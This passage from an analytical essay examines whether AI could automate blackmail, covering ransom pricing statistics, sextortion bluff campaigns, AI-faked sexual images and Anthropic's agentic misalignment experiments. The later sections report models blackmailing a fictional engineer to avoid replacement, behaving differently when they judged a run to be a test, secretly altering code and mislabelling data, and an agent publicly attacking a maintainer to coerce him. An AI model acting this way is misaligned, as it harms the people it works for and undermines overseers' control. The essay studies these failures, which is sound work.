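Nearly all the known victims are organisations, while Russell was writing about individuals. Automated pricing is easier for organisations, because their accounts show roughly what they can afford and published regulations show what a leak might cost them. What a person would pay to hide an affair depends on their marriage, which financial records don't describe. Organisations can also pay far more. Raz and colleagues cite an average ransom of over $2 million in 2025, with gangs preferring a few prominent targets to many small ones.

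They argue that automation will make smaller victims profitable too, since a gang would no longer need skilled staff for each attack. This is plausible, and the plan to threaten individual donors suggests how a gang might move from threatening an organisation to threatening the people in its files.

### Money as a teacher

Russell's case for learning rests on his description of money as the perfect reward signal, and money has advantages in that role. A Bitcoin payment is hard to fake, and it appears on a public ledger where a program can check it. A program rewarded for writing messages that sound frightening might learn to write ones that nobody pays for, but a program rewarded with money earns its reward only by bringing in the money the criminal wants.

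Payments are hard to learn from because they are rare and vary a lot. Suppose a blackmailer wants to know whether to ask for $200 or $500. Four per cent of victims would pay $200 and 2 per cent would pay $500, but the blackmailer does not know this.

| Demand | Share who pay | Average income per victim | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 4% | $8 | $39 |
| $500 | 2% | $10 | $70 |

The $500 demand earns $2 more per victim on average than the $200 demand. But almost everyone pays nothing and a few people pay hundreds of dollars, so the results of a small trial depend mostly on luck. With 100 victims for each demand, the blackmailer would expect four payments of $200 and two of $500. The $200 demand would bring in more money about four times in ten, and the program would then wrongly rate it as more profitable.

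The standard error measures how far an average is likely to be off by chance. With n victims for each demand, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√((39² + 70²) / n) ≈ 80 / √n

A common rule of thumb is to trust a difference only if it is at least two standard errors. For a difference of $2, the standard error must be no more than $1, so n has to be about 6,400. The blackmailer would have to threaten about 12,800 people to compare two prices. Even then, the measured difference would be less than two standard errors in about half of such trials.

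Finding secrets about that many people would be expensive. If one mailbox in 150 contains a usable secret and each mailbox costs $20 to read, as in the earlier example based on the Enron emails, the blackmailer would have to read 1.92 million mailboxes at a cost of about $38 million. The victims would pay about $115,000 in total. Even if reading cost a hundredth as much, the blackmailer would spend more than three times what the victims paid.

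But a reinforcement learning program does not need statistical certainty before it adjusts. It can gradually use the more profitable demand more often, and choosing the wrong one loses only $2 per victim in this example. Large improvements are also much easier to detect than small ones. If a better message doubled the share of people paying $200 from 4 to 8 per cent, about 280 victims for each message would be enough to detect the difference. So a program might improve quickly at first by dropping its worst methods, then more slowly as the remaining differences became smaller.

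Price is only one of the choices a blackmailer makes, though, and a payment does not show which of them produced it. Silence is even harder to interpret, because the victim may have missed the message, disbelieved it, had no money or gone straight to the police.

Payments also arrive late, often after days of bargaining, and victims' responses change in the meantime. Once newspapers and banks start warning people about a particular threat, a message that worked in March may fail by June. Each attempt gives the police evidence and another possible witness, and an arrest is likely to end the training.

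A program trained on payments could also learn that a successful threat had failed, simply because the money never arrived. If JADEPUFFER's Bitcoin address belonged to a stranger, its operator would have received nothing even if a victim had paid in full. The gang that was too busy to collect would have recorded no payment from a company that was trying to pay.

### Does an extortionist need to train anything?

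People usually use reinforcement learning because a program starts out bad at a task. Modern LLMs have already learned from other people's text how to write persuasively, so a blackmailer can ask one for a message. The criminal in Anthropic's case got detailed, personalised demands by giving Claude instructions and stolen files.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well AI-written personal messages work, though in phishing rather than blackmail. The tool it tested searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile and used it to compose an email. The study divided 101 participants into four groups, each sent a different kind of email. In the group sent a fairly ordinary phishing email, 12 per cent clicked on a link. The rate was 54 per cent for both human experts'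 emails and fully automated ones, and 56 per cent for AI emails that people had helped with. The information the tool gathered was accurate and useful for 88 per cent of participants.

With about 25 people in each group, the AI's advantage over the ordinary email is convincing, but its tie with the experts is much less certain. The experts also sent one email to their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The participants had told the researchers their field and where they worked or studied, which made it easier for the tool to find the right person. Clicking a link is also much easier than handing over money under threat. Since much stronger models have replaced those in the experiment, its results are more likely to understate than overstate how well AI now writes such messages. The experiment did not test bargaining, for which there is less evidence.

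The tool in the same study recorded who clicked, and could use the results to revise its prompts and templates. Heiding and colleagues did not try fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task. Clicks and replies are far more common than payments, so a blackmailer could learn from them with fewer victims. But they are less reliable, because a program rewarded for replies might learn to target people who write back angrily and never pay.

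No public case appears to show an AI system trained on extortion payments. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because gangs have reasons to hide such a system. But TITAN boasted that its AI could calculate a ransom, and the boast would have been more frightening if it had also claimed that the AI learned from every victim. A gang that wanted some of the benefit of training could keep a list of which demands had worked and add it to the model's instructions, much as the criminal in Anthropic's case did with attack methods.

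## Bluffs, fake images and models that blackmail on their own

Russell's scenario is easy to confuse with three other kinds of threat. Criminals send millions of emails about webcam footage that does not exist. They also turn ordinary photographs into sexual images and demand money to keep them offline. In experiments, AI models have blackmailed fictional people without anyone telling them to.

| | Real secret | Automation | Tailored to the victim | Learns from payments | Human criminal |
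|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's scenario | Yes | Every step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bluffing emails | No | Sending the emails | Barely: language, sometimes a leaked password | No sign of it | Yes |
| Faked sexual images | No | Making the images | Yes, through the victim's own photographs | No sign of it | Yes |
| Models acting unprompted | Yes, but planted by researchers | Finding the secret and making the threat | Yes | No | No |

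### Emails about footage that does not exist

In a typical bluff, the sender claims that malware infected the recipient's computer during a visit to a pornographic site and filmed them through the webcam. The sender threatens to share the video with the recipient's contacts unless the recipient pays in Bitcoin. The video doesn't exist, but some senders quote one of the recipient's real passwords to make the story more convincing.

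Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019), in *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, traced the money from these emails. Their data came from a commercial spam filter, which collected messages between October 2018 and February 2019 that mentioned Bitcoin, looked like spam and came from a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). About 4.34 million were sextortion emails. The senders kept changing words to get past filters, so the researchers grouped the emails by their last 50 words, where the payment instructions usually appeared. They then read a sample from each group and sorted the groups into 35 campaigns.

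The emails contained 12,533 Bitcoin addresses, but only 245 had received any money. Because Bitcoin transactions are public, the researchers could look for other addresses belonging to the same people. If one transaction spends money from two addresses, the same person or group probably controls both. This brought the total to 485 addresses. The researchers then discarded transfers among the spammers' own addresses and payments that did not match the sums demanded. That left about 2,300 payments, worth between $1.30 million and $1.35 million, over the 11 months from June 2018. They treat this total as a minimum, since they had probably seen only a small part of a worldwide campaign. A single person or group probably controlled the addresses that received 88 per cent of the money.

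The emails were cheap to send. Using earlier research on spam, Paquet-Clouston and colleagues assume that the senders rented a botnet for $10,000 a month, enough for 100 million emails. If the senders used all of that capacity, they sent 1.1 billion emails and about one recipient in 470,000 paid. They would then have spent about $47 to get each payment, which brought in about $576. The blackmailer in the earlier example based on the Enron emails had to spend $30,000 on reading mailboxes for each payment.

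So criminals were able to threaten millions of people without AI and without knowing anybody's secrets. That counts against the idea that the difficulty of finding secrets had held extortion back. The senders didn't need to know who had watched pornography, because the recipients knew, and some of them imagined the remaining details. Nearly everyone ignored the bluffs, but a person who received a copy of their own messages to a lover would find the threat much harder to dismiss. Finding real secrets could therefore raise both the share of people who pay and the amount each pays.

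The senders put little effort into tailoring their emails. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues checked a random quarter of the distinctive passwords in the emails against 21 public data breaches and found 51 per cent of them there, so the senders had probably copied them from old leaks. They did not demand more money when they quoted a password or phone number. They asked for an average of $745 in English and $249 in Spanish, a difference the researchers could not explain.

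They also do not seem to have learned from the payments. They reused the same Bitcoin addresses in different campaigns and languages, so they could not easily tell which message had persuaded someone to pay. Giving each version of the message its own address would have solved this. If they had split the emails evenly between two versions, 2,300 payments would have been enough to detect a difference of about 10 per cent in how often each one worked. The operation made the large number of attempts that Russell's argument about learning depends on, but its owners apparently did not use the results. Perhaps they saw little reason to improve a scheme that was already profitable.

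Extortion remains common, according to newer figures, which count complaints rather than payments. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025, out of more than a million complaints. According to the news site PPC Land, sextortion accounted for more than 75,000 complaints that year. Neither total separates bluffs from threats to publish real pictures. The true number of threats could be much higher, because people who delete a bluffing email rarely report it, and people with something to hide have good reason not to contact the police.

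### Sexual images made from ordinary photographs

AI image generators let criminals threaten people with realistic pictures of things that never happened. The criminal needs only a photograph of the victim, often available on social media. Such a picture is not compromising material in Russell's sense, because it reveals no true information. His proposed penalties for fabricated recordings would cover it.

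A British case shows how few private facts the method requires. *New guidance for parents and carers* (2026), from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that gets child sexual abuse images removed from the internet, describes a gang that took pupils' pictures from a school's website. The gang used AI to turn them into more than 100 sexual images, then tried to make the school pay to keep the images offline. The foundation acted to stop anyone from uploading them. AI made the images, but nothing in the account suggests that it chose the school, wrote the demand or handled the money.

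The foundation and the counselling service Childline also run Report Remove, a British service that lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. It received 1,894 reports in 2025, 66 per cent more than in 2024, and analysts confirmed illegal images in 1,175 of them, according to IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026). More than a third of the confirmed cases involved sextortion. By October 2026, sextortion reports for the year had passed the 2025 total, and 95 per cent involved boys, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

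Since 2025 the service has also asked children whether they think an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) gives 397 such reports for all of 2025, about 21 per cent of that year's total, and 420 for the first half of 2026. Among confirmed cases, the number rose from 221 to 268. These are the most useful figures available on faked images, but they rely on the child's judgement and include ordinary photo editing as well as AI. They also do not show how many of these children had received a demand. A bully might circulate a fake without asking for anything, and a sextortionist might hold a real picture that the child had sent.

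American figures don't separate them clearly either. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than 400,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2025, up from 4,700 in 2023. But EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* notes that these are tips, not individual victims, and that many do not establish what part AI played. The FBI counts sextortion separately from AI-related crime, which caused losses of $893 million in 2025 according to PPC Land. The published totals therefore don't show how much sextortion involved AI.

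### Could fakes make real blackmail harder?

If everyone knows that software can fake a photograph or a private message, a victim with a real secret can claim that the evidence is fake. By this argument, easily made fakes should gradually make genuine material less valuable to blackmailers too, so automated blackmail would become less profitable just as it became technically possible.

Denial helps a victim only to the extent that disbelief removes the harm. Suppose a victim compares the demand with the harm they expect from publication. Let q be the chance that other people believe the material, H the harm if they do, and h the harm if they don't. The most the victim would pay is then

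qH + (1 − q)h

Suppose the picture would be as bad for the victim as losing $5,000 if people believed it, and as bad as losing $1,000 if they didn't. If fakes become so common that q, the chance that people believe the picture, falls from 90 to 50 per cent, the most the victim would pay falls from $4,600 to $3,000. But if the picture would be almost as humiliating when people thought it was fake, so that h, the harm in that case, is $4,000, the maximum falls only from $4,900 to $4,500.

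For sexual images, h is often high. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, the charity that runs Childline, says children who get in touch about fake sexual images of themselves are frightened, ashamed and unsure where to turn. The school could have proved the gang's pictures were fake by pointing to the originals on its own website, yet the gang still expected it to pay. Any pressure on the school came from the distress the images would cause and the fear that they would spread, so the threat could work without deceiving anyone.

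Secrets found in someone's correspondence are harder to deny because the details can be checked. The Enron trader's emails mentioned particular people and meetings that a suspicious spouse could look into, and a blackmailer could send enough detail to make this easy. The trader might persuade strangers that the emails were forged, but the trader's wife was the person who mattered. Denial will probably work best against a single picture or recording shown to people who do not know the victim.

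Fakes also increase the number of possible victims, since anyone with a photograph online can receive a threat. Even if each threat became less effective, criminals could make more money overall by sending more of them. Services that block an image before it spreads can help against both real and fake pictures, but they don't stop a blackmailer from messaging a husband about an affair.

### An AI model that found an affair

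In the best-known example of AI blackmail, the model acted on its own, with no criminal directing it. The safety report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 describes a test that used fictional emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Willison quotes the report's description of the test in *Agentic Misalignment*.

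In June 2025 Anthropic published a fuller study of this behaviour, which it called agentic misalignment, meaning that an AI system acting on someone's behalf pursues its own aims against that person's wishes. The researchers tested 16 models from several companies in similar situations. In the blackmail test, the model worked at a fictional company and found in the company's email a plan to replace it and evidence of an executive's affair. The researchers had optimised their prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they worked unchanged on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1, according to thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. This suggests that the behaviour was not specific to one company's training.

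Some of the models exposed the affair without making a demand, so they did not blackmail anyone. Claude emailed the executive's wife, and Gemini sent the incriminating messages to every employee.

In Anthropic's test, as in Russell's scenario, the models read private correspondence, recognised something a particular person wanted hidden and used it in a threat written for that person. But the researchers had planted the affair in the emails, so Carlini and colleagues' search of the Enron emails is better evidence that AI can find secrets in real mail. Also, no money was paid in Anthropic's test, there was only one victim, and the model could not learn from the outcome because nothing carried over to another attempt.

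The more important difference is that Russell's blackmailer does what its owner intends, while the model in Anthropic's test acted against the company using it, to prevent its own replacement. Russell discusses these problems separately in *Human Compatible*, covering misuse by people in chapter 4 and the loss of human control over AI from chapter 5 onwards. The experiment belongs with the later chapters, although the model's method resembles the blackmail described in chapter 4.

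### Did the contrived setting produce the blackmail?

Critics objected that the experiment was artificial, since few real inboxes contain both a plan to shut down an AI model and proof that the person responsible is having an affair. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". That is a reasonable purpose for a demonstration, but it means that the blackmail rates are not estimates of how often models would blackmail people in real workplaces.

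When the researchers asked Claude to decide whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. One would expect the opposite if, as in the objection, Claude had simply been playing along with an obvious exercise. But Claude's answers are weak evidence of what it had recognised, and the difference does not show that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail, because something else about a run could have affected both.

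Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* that partly supports the critics, because it implies that the dramatic setting contributed to the result. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI character might in the science fiction it had read in training. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations, with little practice using tools such as email, so it did not reliably override what Claude had learned from fiction. In a related test involving sabotage, the model behaved worse when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude. A real workplace could still contain similar cues, and knowing that the model got the idea from fiction would do little to help the victim of a real threat.

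At the time, the experimenters attributed the lack of real cases to limits on AI agents. Many could read email but not send it, or needed a person's approval before acting. That explanation has become less reassuring as companies have given agents wider permissions.

### Later training and tests

Kutasov and colleagues used the same blackmail test to find out which kinds of training would stop the behaviour. They worked with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, including versions from before safety training. Both models finished their initial training before the 2025 study came out, so they couldn't have learned about the test in that training. For some comparisons, the researchers averaged results from three tests, on blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

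The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation, but the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a person had the ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, reduced it to about 1 per cent. Those conversations looked very different from the test, which makes it less likely that the model had just memorised the right answer to one kind of question.

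In another experiment, on the blackmail test alone, the researchers trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about AIs behaving well, none of them specifically about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

A low blackmail rate on this test does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero after training on situations resembling the test, but in less familiar situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

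Researchers have since looked for other ways models act against their users. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested newer models in simulated workplaces and found that some secretly changed code, mislabelled data and coached people to disclose confidential information. They also found models helping users commit fraud, a different kind of failure because the model does what the user wants. Blackmail was not among the new cases. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them to particular models, so their results don't show how often models fail in ordinary use either.

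They also cite one incident outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program library for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an article attacking the volunteer personally, to make him reverse the decision. This was an attempt to coerce a particular person, so it is close to the second use Russell mentions in his parenthesis. But the agent published first, so it was not offering to keep a secret in return for compliance. Such an attack can also work with public facts or false claims.

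### How official assessments describe the problem

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI published by the British government, covers blackmail and extortion mainly as uses of AI-generated content. According to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, criminals use generated text, audio, images and video for these crimes, as well as for scams, defamation and sexual images made without consent. The security association ASIS lists extortion under deepfakes in its summary, and quotes the finding that accessible tools have "substantially lowered the barrier" to producing harmful content at scale.

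This description fits the gang that threatened the school much better than it fits Russell's blackmailer, whose material is true and whose main advantage is being able to find it. The report classifies failures in which AI systems act outside their intended limits separately, as malfunctions.

AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the report as finding that individual cases of these crimes are well established but systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. The FBI's separate totals for sextortion and AI-related crime have the same weakness. If somebody used an AI model to find evidence of an affair in stolen emails and demanded money from the person who wrote them, the FBI could count the complaint as extortion without recording that software had found the secret.
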